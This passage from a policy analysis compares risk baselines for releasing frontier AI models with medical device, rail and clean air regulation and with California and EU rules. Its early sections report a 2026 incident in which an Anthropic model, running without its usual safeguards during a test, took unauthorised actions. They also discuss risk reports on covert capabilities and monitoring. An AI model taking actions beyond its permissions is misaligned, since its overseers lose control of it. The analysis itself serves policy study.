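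Anthropic has kept the division between the two versions. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through vetting programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. Anthropic relaxes its safeguards because of who the customer is, not because of a rival's release.

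Customers also influence the public version. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), its September announcement of the previous pair of models, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 addressed feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and that typical work would cost about 25% less. A company that adjusts its filters because customers complain is under ordinary commercial pressure, which it would also face with a fixed baseline.

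### Two pauses in one summer

OpenAI faced a similar decision with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes the new safety practices OpenAI introduced after finding that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's competitor clause would have been hard to use because Anthropic's public model had strict safeguards.

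That fits the earlier example, in which a careful Developer A leaves most of the burden in place for B. But OpenAI would have done the same without the clause if it had simply been worried. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave a reason that concerned only OpenAI's own models. He wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment.

In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest Risk Report. About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)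 adds that the models involved were running without their normal cybersecurity safeguards as part of a test. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

OpenAI had disclosed a pause first. Two leading developers that both stop some of their training in the same year don't closely match the racing developers in models of competition. But both were reacting to trouble with AI agents, and neither needed to know about the other's product to do so. A baseline for releases has little effect on such a decision, because the danger arose during testing, before any customer had the new AI models. Axios also noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

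### What the Risk Reports argue

If Anthropic relied on marginal risk, it would have to explain that in its Risk Reports. It published one in February 2026 and another on 14 August. In the August report, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case about misalignment in high-stakes settings on eight claims, none of which is a comparison with a rival's model. It argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe.

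The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February. The rating is a claim about absolute risk, which the first developer could make as easily as a later one.

A company that rates absolute risk as low doesn't need a marginal risk argument. A company that makes no such argument may therefore have met a demanding standard, or it may have rated the risk too leniently. METR's review offers some reassurance on this point. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned Anthropic's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

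The August report also shows how outsiders can misjudge a rival's safeguards. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the company's chats with contractors, about 133 million in total. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger may have been modest. But a competitor that assessed Anthropic's protections during those eleven months would have overrated them, because only Anthropic was in a position to know about the gap. For a follower, overrating a rival's protections is a safer mistake than underrating them.

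### The research threshold and the lead

Anthropic's promise to delay if it was clearly in front had its first possible test in November 2026, when the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner traces how its stock-market filings changed over about two weeks. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November filing, which reported that it had met the threshold, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

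The measured acceleration behind the finding was close to the required factor of two. In August Anthropic had put it below two, and METR calculated from the unredacted figures that it was 1.97. But the finding itself rests on forecasts. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts about future models, so the people who could check the finding mostly can't see what it was based on.

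Meeting the threshold didn't by itself oblige Anthropic to wait, because the commitment also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. At the end of November, Amodei described US frontier companies as "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If they are that close, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model.

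The finding also did not automatically bring in outside reviewers. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has itself crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have crossed it, according to the company's published assessment, which Zinner quotes. GovAI explains that the threshold does require Anthropic to work towards the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap, regardless of competitors. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

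### The delay of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

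Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei didn't present the delay as the policy's commitment taking effect, and called the company's actions first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation that the essay proposes. The delay is therefore evidence that a leading developer will sometimes slow down without a duty to do so, but not that the duty works.

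Anthropic may have given up little by delaying training for six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model by the AI Futures Project in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The forecasters think this slightly underestimates the effect. In the model, most of the six weeks is recoverable because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

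In the same model, a less conspicuous measure has a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Keeping this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's figures, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

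If the training delay sets progress back by only a few days, it does little to protect the public and barely reduces Anthropic's lead, so it would be weak evidence that a first mover will sacrifice a lead for safety. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That may be right commercially, because customers could have to wait six weeks longer for a better product even if the research behind it barely slows. It won't be clear until some months into 2027 whether a rival overtakes Anthropic in that time.

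### How far behind the followers are

In the same passage, Amodei says US companies are generally no more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has some reason to make the race sound close, since a six-week delay looks more generous when the lead is short. But Lifland, who wants a far longer slowdown than Anthropic is offering, also thinks the US lead over China is far shorter than the many years it would take to make AI safe.

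The gpt-oss tests give a rough check on how quickly downloadable models follow closed ones. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and by August anyone with enough money and skill could have retrained gpt-oss to match it on SecureBio's biology tests. This gap of about four months understates how far downloadable models trailed the leaders, because o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model by August. In July, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

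These gaps are short compared with the time safeguards can take. Developer C in the running example spent a year on its safeguards, and a US company that took that long would probably fall behind several rivals. The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 fit within the usual gap, which may partly explain why Anthropic still led when it released the guarded version. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead if the developer could not make up any of the lost time.

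Amodei argues for staying in front because a leader has more influence on how others behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that leads in order to raise standards also induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Amodei concedes that a company can also raise standards from second place, though less powerfully. When companies are only a few months apart, one that slips to second still has recent models, staff whom others want to hire and customers who compare it with the leader. It would lose some influence, but probably not most of it.

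For misuse, the most important gap is the time between the first guarded release and the first equally capable model that people can download and strip of its safeguards. Amodei's 6–12 months is a reasonable guess for this gap too, because the open-weight models that OpenAI used as its baseline in 2025 all came from Chinese developers. If that guess is right, a first mover's filters would keep a dangerous capability from most attackers for perhaps half a year to a year, after which a follower could truthfully say that the capability was already available. Developers of open-weight models could lengthen that period if they found safeguards that survive retraining, but a single developer could end it for everyone by releasing an equally capable model without such safeguards.

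## What other regulated industries show about first movers and followers

No AI developer has yet worked for long under a rolling baseline that an outside body enforces, but US medical device makers have worked under something close to one since 1976. They can sell most new devices by showing that each is as safe and effective as one already on the market, while a company with a device unlike any on the market faces a heavier review.

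### How a device passes by comparison

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III high-risk ones such as pacemakers. Under the rules set out in the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a new type of device starts in class III by default. Its maker can avoid that by comparison:

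1. The maker picks a "predicate", a similar device that someone has already marketed legally.
2. At least 90 days before it starts selling, the maker sends the FDA a notification, known as a 510(k) after the section of the law that requires it.
3. The FDA checks that the two devices have the same intended use. If the technology differs, it also checks that the new device is at least as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety.
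4. If the answers are yes, the FDA finds the devices "substantially equivalent" and puts the new one in the predicate's class. Later makers can then cite the new device as a predicate too.

About 98% of the devices that need review before sale get through this way, according to Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

A device without a predicate takes a harder route. If the device is high-risk, the maker needs full premarket approval and has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently, usually with clinical data. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the maker must show that the available controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Once the FDA grants the request, other makers can cite the new device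 as a predicate and use what the FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) calls the "less burdensome" 510(k) route.

The pioneer is much like Developer A in the running example, and the next maker is like Developer B. But the pioneer can't sell its device until the FDA has authorized it. When the FDA grants a De Novo request for a class II device, it also sets "special controls", such as performance standards or patient registries, which followers must meet too. A follower therefore has less to prove but still needs the safeguards, whereas B avoided both the proof and the safeguards. The FDA also publishes a summary of the pioneer's evidence, so followers have a good idea of what they will need to show.

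The rule was created partly to protect latecomers. Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on sale, so without the rule a new company making the same product would have had to meet a requirement that its established rivals never faced. The FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, a 1986 memo, warned that new makers would lack "marketing equity" if the agency judged equivalence too narrowly, and that devices with new risks would reach patients without adequate control if it judged equivalence too broadly.

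### What going first costs

The best measurements of the pioneer's burden come from the economist Ariel Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which used FDA records of 847 high-risk devices submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gives each narrow type of device a product code, and Stern compared the first device in each code with those that came later, adjusting for the firm, the year, the medical specialty and whether the FDA had expedited the review. Stern did the same for 693 drugs.

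| | High-risk devices | Drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval time | 18.1 months | 23.5 months |
| Average for the first product of its type | 21.5 months | 19.3 months |
| Effect of each later place in the queue | about 1% shorter | about 2% longer |

Pioneering devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review than the first follower to apply after the pioneer's approval, and the delay fell almost entirely on the first entrant.

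Every device in the study had to go through full premarket approval, so these figures don't measure the effect of the 510(k) shortcut. The situation is closer to a fixed baseline, since every device faced the same formal test, yet the first mover still bore a greater burden. The two-developer model's assumption that a fixed baseline burdens both developers equally now looks oversimplified.

Unfamiliar technology doesn't seem to be the main reason for the delay. Among heart devices, the first product in a product code took five to seven months longer to approve, even when the FDA had already approved something that worked in much the same way. Publishing a list of what the FDA wanted to see helped. After it issued such guidance for nine product codes, approval times fell by about six months compared with similar devices that had no guidance, though only 15 of the 64 approvals in those codes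 came afterwards. Drug trials follow a settled format, which may be why the first drug of its type doesn't face the same delay.

AI developers are in the same position as the device makers, or a worse one, because nobody has settled what evidence would show that a model's safeguards are good enough. Agreed tests would make it easier to go first, even if the rolling baseline stayed the same, and would weaken any reason it gives developers to wait.

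Stern estimated that the delay cost pioneers about 7% of the roughly $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market, but they then had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years. For most companies the head start was probably worth more than the extra burden, so the simple model predicts that they would still want to lead. Companies short of money should be more reluctant, and Stern found some sign of this among makers of heart devices. Small private firms made up 7–17% of pioneers and 14–23% of followers, depending on the definition, but none of these differences was significant at the usual 5% level. The published version, Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), likewise concludes that small firms are less likely to be pioneers.

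Stern could see only devices that the FDA approved, so a true war of attrition, in which every company waits for another to pioneer a product, would not appear in the data.

Another part of Stern's dissertation suggests that followers benefit when a pioneer wins approval. It covers 1,545 outside experts who voted on new products at 110 FDA advisory meetings. Those with recent financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely than the rest to vote for a new device, and experts with ties to the applicant's competitors accounted for the difference. They may have voted yes to make approval easier for later products from the companies that paid them. Or people who are optimistic about medical technology may be more likely both to take industry money and to vote yes. The pattern seemed stronger for early entrants, as we would expect if the first explanation were right, but the sample was too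 small to settle the question.

### The ancestry of a metal hip

Stern studied the burden on the first mover. The 510(k) route bears on a separate question, whether one release permits those that follow, because each device can become the reference for the next.

*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one of these chains back to its beginning. In July 2008 the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL metal hip without a clinical study. Its ancestry ran back more than five decades through 95 devices, including 52 versions of the part that fits into the hip socket. The chain began with three metal hips from before 1976. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

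The ASR XL also failed often. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for hip replacements in general. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year.

The comparison failed in two ways. Equivalence to a hip that nobody had shown to be safe proved very little about the new hip's safety, even if the FDA judged the equivalence accurately. The new hip also had what the researchers called a "split predicate". Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. An AI developer could likewise cite one rival's model for biological knowledge and another's for skill with laboratory software, when no existing model has both.

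Metal hip implants weren't supposed to take the comparison route. They were class III devices, which Congress had always meant to go through full approval, but a temporary exception from 1976 still covered 19 types of high-risk device at the end of 2012. The case is therefore better evidence of how a comparison rule works for dangerous products, which are the ones that matter for AI safety frameworks, than of how it works for ordinary ones.

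Medical device researchers call risk creep "predicate creep". *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes it as a cycle in which repeated clearances, each based on a slightly different predicate, gradually change the technology. In the AI example, five developers could each add 0.1 percentage points of risk because the rule allowed it. The 510(k) rule allows no loss of safety at any step, which should prevent creep, but in practice the comparison isn't precise enough to do so.

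There is often little public evidence for making the comparison. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two predated the 1976 law, and the FDA's database had no summary for six others. The makers of the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have had more evidence in its files, but a competitor or a surgeon could not have looked it up.

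### Devices descended from recalled ones

One faulty hip implant could be due to chance. Kadakia and colleagues tested whether a faulty predicate is generally a warning sign (*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, 2023). They examined all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. The FDA reserves Class I for faults with a high probability of serious harm or death.

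The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of them (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. For 50 of the 104, at least one of those later devices had a Class I recall. Devices cleared through a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices whose predicates had no such recall. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.6 to 11.4, but lies entirely above 1, the value that would indicate no difference.

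The 44% applies only to devices that were themselves recalled, and the share among all devices could be much lower. The 6.4 ratio doesn't prove that the bad predicate caused the later fault. Some kinds of device fail often whatever their predicates, some companies have poor quality control, and matching may not have removed all of these differences. But a ratio that large would still be useful to a regulator deciding which devices to check more carefully.

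A companion study found a weaker link with a different measure. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 81% more likely than average to be recalled, MedTech Dive reported. But devices that cited older predicates had fewer recalls, which complicates the lesson of the hip, since it descended from very old devices. When a design has been in use for decades, its faults have had time to appear, provided someone is watching for them. A rolling baseline for AI tends to be the newest and most capable model, whose faults have had the least time to appear.

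### The defence of 510(k), and its reforms

The FDA defends the 510(k) route in *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*. It argues that requiring full approval for every device would delay treatment and take its staff away from the most dangerous products. It also says 510(k) reviews are more thorough than critics suggest. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages, and fewer than 2% of devices on this route have a Class I or Class II recall in a year.

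Recall rates also favor 510(k) over full premarket approval, but they can't show which review works better, because full approval is for devices such as pacemakers and heart valves, which can kill when they fail. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found a recall rate 2.7 times as high among those with full approval as among 510(k) devices. For the most serious recalls, the ratio was 7.3. The paper also found that 97% of recalled devices came through 510(k), but nearly all reviewed devices do, so that figure isn't much use for comparing the routes either.

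Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* has stronger evidence for lighter review. Device types that the FDA had deregulated saw more innovation, more new companies and lower prices, with no increase in severe adverse events. Those events became rarer for mature technologies and where liability was higher. Rogers thinks that product standards and the threat of lawsuits partly replaced review. On that evidence, relieving B of its burden would be less dangerous if the victims of an attack could sue B successfully, but nobody knows yet whether they could.

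Reform has been slow. A recalled device can still serve as a predicate unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. A voluntary recall like DePuy's doesn't disqualify a device. A researcher on the 2023 study told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

The FDA can move a whole type of device up to full approval, which disqualifies devices of that type as predicates. Congress made this easier in 2012 by letting the agency do it by order instead of by regulation. The FDA has removed 1,758 devices as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since the start of 2012. It removed metal-on-metal hip implants in 2016, 26 years after Congress told it to schedule the move to full approval for high-risk devices. In 2023 the FDA also drafted nonbinding advice that makers should prefer predicates without known safety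 problems.

In the running example, the baseline should fall back towards 1.0% if A withdraws its model. The history of 510(k) suggests this won't happen automatically. Unless the rule excludes withdrawn products, companies can keep citing them for decades.

### Trains and the choice of reference

GAMAB, the European rail principle, resembles the 510(k) test in requiring a new product to be at least as safe as an existing one. A device maker chooses its own predicate and can pick a poor one, but GAMAB's reference is the state of the art. The word "globally" in GAMAB's name means that a new railway may carry more risk in one part, as long as its total risk is no higher than the reference's.

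The European Union's 2013 regulation on railway risk assessment lets an engineer argue that a system is safe by comparing it with a similar reference system, but only if the reference system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today. The three discontinued metal hips would surely have failed that condition.

A similar rule for AI would ignore A's unguarded model. B would have to match the safest model of equal capability or, if there were none, show that its model is safe without relying on a comparison, as A should have done. A careless release would not excuse later developers, but a careful one would raise the standard they have to meet. That is hard on latecomers, though less so if they can copy the leader's methods. GAMAB also compares products with those of competitors, so critics who object to any comparison with rivals are making too broad an objection.

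### Clean air and the shared allowance

The US Clean Air Act, by contrast, puts the burden on later entrants. In 1977, Congress decided that air already meeting national standards should not get much worse. The law sets an "increment", the most by which pollution may rise above a baseline concentration. The first company to file a complete application for a major new plant in an area fixes the baseline date, and later changes in emissions count against the same increment. A plant that closes or cuts its emissions frees up some of the increment.

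For fine particles, the increment in most areas is 4 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a year. Suppose the first plant uses 2.5 and the second uses 1. A third plant that would add 1 has only 0.5 left, so it must halve its emissions or persuade an existing plant to reduce its own. It may be cleaner than the first plant and still not get a permit. The same thing happened to careful Developer C under the stricter version of the fixed baseline, which counted the total risk from every model so far.

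Permitting agencies usually hand out the allowance first come, first served, which gives companies a reason to hurry. In the simple model, going first was worth 100 and following was worth 70. If the shared allowance runs out and lowers the follower's payoff by 50, to 20, the reward for being first grows from 30 to 80. If a rolling baseline instead took the same 50 from the leader, the leader would end up 20 worse off than the follower. Critics who say that rolling baselines reward speed may therefore have the wrong rule in mind, because a fixed baseline with a shared cap rewards it far more directly.

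The Clean Air Act softens this in two ways. Every major new plant must use the best available control technology, even when plenty of the allowance is left, so the first applicant can't just pollute up to the limit. An agency could also hold back part of the allowance for later applicants, so it doesn't have to be first come, first served. A shared risk allowance for AI would need similar rules to avoid a rush. It would also need a unit that regulators can measure. They can measure the particles in a cubic metre of air, but whether an AI system adds a tenth of a percentage point of catastrophic risk is mostly a matter of judgment.

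### Where the comparison with AI breaks

In all three industries, someone other than the company can overrule it. A device maker that claims equivalence has to convince an agency that can ask for more data and, at least for recent predicates, may have the rival's application on file. An AI developer that applies its own competitor clause has much less information about the rival's model and nobody to overrule it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Even with a regulator in charge, the 510(k) route cleared the ASR XL, a hip implant that was later recalled, and a company judging its own case would probably do worse.

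AI misuse also harms people differently than faulty medical devices do. A bad hip implant injures the patient who has it, and the damage grows with the number of patients. If one company sells bad hips, a second company that makes good ones still protects every patient it treats, so it can't argue that its care is pointless. An AI developer can sometimes make that argument, because an attacker it turns away may get the same help from someone else. B therefore has a better argument about misuse than any device maker had. Chatbots that give harmful health advice are more like hips, so the evidence from devices should apply to them fairly well.

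Customer demand also works differently for hip implants and AI models. Surgeons avoid an implant once they know that it fails, and DePuy cited "declining demand" when it withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, a year before the worldwide recall. But the small group of AI users who are planning attacks look for the model with the weakest safeguards.

Device regulators can also count failures. In the Australian registry, the ASR hip's high rate of repeat surgery became evident after nine months. By contrast, even if the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack rose from 1.0% to 1.5%, there would most likely be no attack for decades, and so no failures to count. If predicate creep could go unnoticed in products whose failures are recorded in hospitals, risk creep in AI will be much harder to see.

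Research on dangerous viruses avoids some of these problems, because the possible harm is catastrophic and the risk is compared with what other laboratories already do. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes regard the added risk from one more as fairly low, while work on a novel pathogen is more likely to be unacceptable. This is a rolling baseline, and it leaves the later laboratory with less risk to justify. But the work takes place under strict oversight, and a laboratory can't relax its containment just because another one does.

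## Laws and proposals that fix or limit the baseline

Rules in force in California and the European Union limit how far an AI developer can rely on its rivals' models as a risk baseline. The two sets of rules differ on which models a developer may count.

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model "will materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

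The definition excludes information that the public can already get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data, so no rival's chatbot counts as such a source. Neither do the developer's own earlier models, a point Koessler and colleagues had found unclear in discussions of the baseline. Developer B can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not A's model. The word "contribute" also disadvantages B, because B's model can contribute to an attack that A's would also have made possible.

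The baseline could still roll a little. A specialised protein-design tool may not be a foundation model, so its published results could count towards the baseline. If someone posts A's answers on a website, B could argue that the website is now a separate source. But the exclusion applies only to information, and a model's help in troubleshooting one person's failed experiment probably has no public equivalent.

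SB 53 fixes the baseline only for recognising a risk, and lets developers decide how much risk to accept. Each large developer writes a framework that defines its own thresholds and describes how it will apply safeguards, and must then comply with it. If B's framework contains a competitor clause, B can probably admit that its model poses a catastrophic risk, lower its safeguards because of A, and still comply. If it has no such clause, B can add one, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

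A threshold like Meta's fits the law less well, because a model that doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack may still pose a catastrophic risk under the statute. It is unclear whether California could object, because the law requires developers to describe their approach to thresholds but sets no minimum. The law also doesn't require an outsider to check. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the exemption for public information among amendments that also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

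### The European Union's Code of Practice

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security rules that developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says these rules are relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

The Code most clearly allows comparison with other models for security, meaning protection against theft and unauthorised access. A developer needn't meet the security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free.

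This is a narrow rolling baseline. A rival's closed model doesn't count, however capable it is. An open-weight model that is only equally capable doesn't count either, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the same reading. If A publishes its weights, B still has to protect an equally capable model, but a developer with a less capable model does not. The exemption doesn't specify which capabilities matter, even though a model could be worse than the best open-weight model at nearly everything and still be better at virology.

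For safety, the Code lets a developer proceed only if the large-scale risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, with a margin for error. The developer must normally define risk tiers by what the model can do. Other models could still influence the decision, because the developer writes the acceptance criteria and the Code suggests market analyses of other models' capabilities as one source of background information. Williams and colleagues concluded that comparison with competitors seems permissible for security and is less clear for safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so even someone involved in the drafting found this point unclear. But the drafters wrote an explicit exemption for security and none for safety, which favours the stricter interpretation if the omission was deliberate.

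Even if regulators allowed B to cite A's model as justification, the Code would require B to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, such as A withdrawing its model or adding safeguards. B would have to update its report if either happened.

The Code also lightens some duties for developers whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". They do not have to give independent evaluators free access after release, update their report every six months or publish summaries. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, they can also skip independent evaluations if the reference model has already been shown to comply with the Code.

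This resembles the FDA's 510(k) route, except that the reference has to be safe, not just on sale, so A's unguarded model shouldn't qualify. If A had been careful, B could in principle use A's model as its reference and avoid some scrutiny, though it would still need safeguards. But B has to justify in its report how both models meet the criteria, which is much easier when the reference is B's own previous model. The reduced scrutiny will therefore probably benefit mostly companies that update their own products.

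### Three bills in Congress

In July 2026, a bipartisan group in the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office called it a "risk-based framework" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), which could describe either kind of test. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation says the bill, as introduced, would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment.

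Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models. It is unclear whether they would judge danger by absolute or marginal risk.

The draft that preceded FRONTIER may have left rivals' models out of the baseline, as California does, but the evidence is weak. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists three differences between the draft's definitions and those in state laws such as SB 53, and the treatment of public information isn't one of them. The draft didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so its definition could cover damage that builds up through many smaller incidents.

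The choice of test would matter less under MONITOR, which would require approval before release. A regulator could refuse to approve A's model without safeguards, and B could not then cite its release. If the regulator could only suspend models, A's might be on sale for months before the regulator acted, and the regulator would have to decide in the meantime whether B could follow.

### How six rules would treat A, B and C

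The table applies six possible rules to the running example, in which the yearly chance of an attack starts at 1.0% and each unguarded model would by itself raise it to 1.5%.

| Rule | If all three developers obey | If A has already released an unguarded model |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed baseline | All build safeguards before release | B and C build safeguards, and A keeps its advantage |
| Two published figures | All may release, and all publish both figures | B may release, but must publish the larger figure too |
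| Shared cap of 1.2% | A builds safeguards and may use up the allowance | B and C wait, however careful they are |
| Stay safer than the rival | The first release sets the minimum | B adds a token filter, and C may drop most of its safeguards |
| Outside body moves the baseline | All build safeguards | B keeps its safeguards unless the body excuses it |
| Scrutiny by distance from the frontier | A faces the most scrutiny | B and C face less, but absolute limits still apply |

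### One fixed baseline for everyone

A fixed baseline that binds every developer removes C's handicap, because A and B have to build safeguards too.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a static standard "could handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards". It adds that a developer might be unable to sustain such a standard without industry-wide or international rules. The handicap was large in the earlier example, where D, the developer that ignores the test, earned 100 by releasing first without safeguards, and a careful follower under a fixed baseline earned 10. If the rule also bound D, D would earn 50 and the follower would still earn 10. The gap would shrink from 90 to 40, and the remaining 40 would be due to D's head start.

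The Forum's argument is therefore strong against a fixed baseline that only careful companies adopt, but weak against one that binds every company. In 2025 the Forum's members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They could have removed much of the handicap by all adopting the same baseline, though they would still have faced rivals outside the group and possibly antitrust problems. The Forum also accepts that under a marginal approach, an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for all the others.

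The Forum's other objection is that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. This is a real problem for a baseline that freezes the whole world in 2023, and it can even favour a dangerous model. Suppose better vaccines cut the chance of an attack without the AI capability from 1.0% to 0.6%, and an unguarded model would raise it to 0.9%. The model seems to make the world safer when compared with the old 1.0%, but it fails when compared with a world with the new vaccines but without the model, because it adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk.

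The remedy is to hold AI constant in the baseline and update everything else. SB 53 does roughly this, since its comparison includes whatever the public can find today outside foundation models. This baseline gets harder to estimate each year. Researchers can limit a comparison group to a search engine, but the group is still using AI if the search engine writes its answers with a language model.

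### Publishing both figures

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about risk factors. Reporting against both baselines would go further than this recommendation. A would publish 0.5 percentage points for both baselines, while B would publish 0.05 points against a world that contains A's model and 0.5 points against a world without either model.

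The rule requires each developer to do a second assessment, but it doesn't make anyone delay a release. B can still release its unguarded model and lead its press release with the smaller number. The larger number matters only if a regulator, a court or a big customer acts on it.

Both figures would make risk creep easier to see. When five developers each add 0.1 points through a slightly more capable model, the fifth would have to report 0.5 points as well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. Whether it does depends partly on how the rule defines a small increase:

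| Each release may add | After 10 releases | After 20 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% of the existing risk | 2.6% | 6.7% |

Both rows start from 1.0%. The paper also notes that more models are released each year, which would speed up either kind of growth.

Alaga and Chen add that developers should be prepared to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company that runs a model on its own servers can prepare by keeping stronger filters ready. A company that publishes weights has to choose its safeguards before release.

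### A shared cap on total risk

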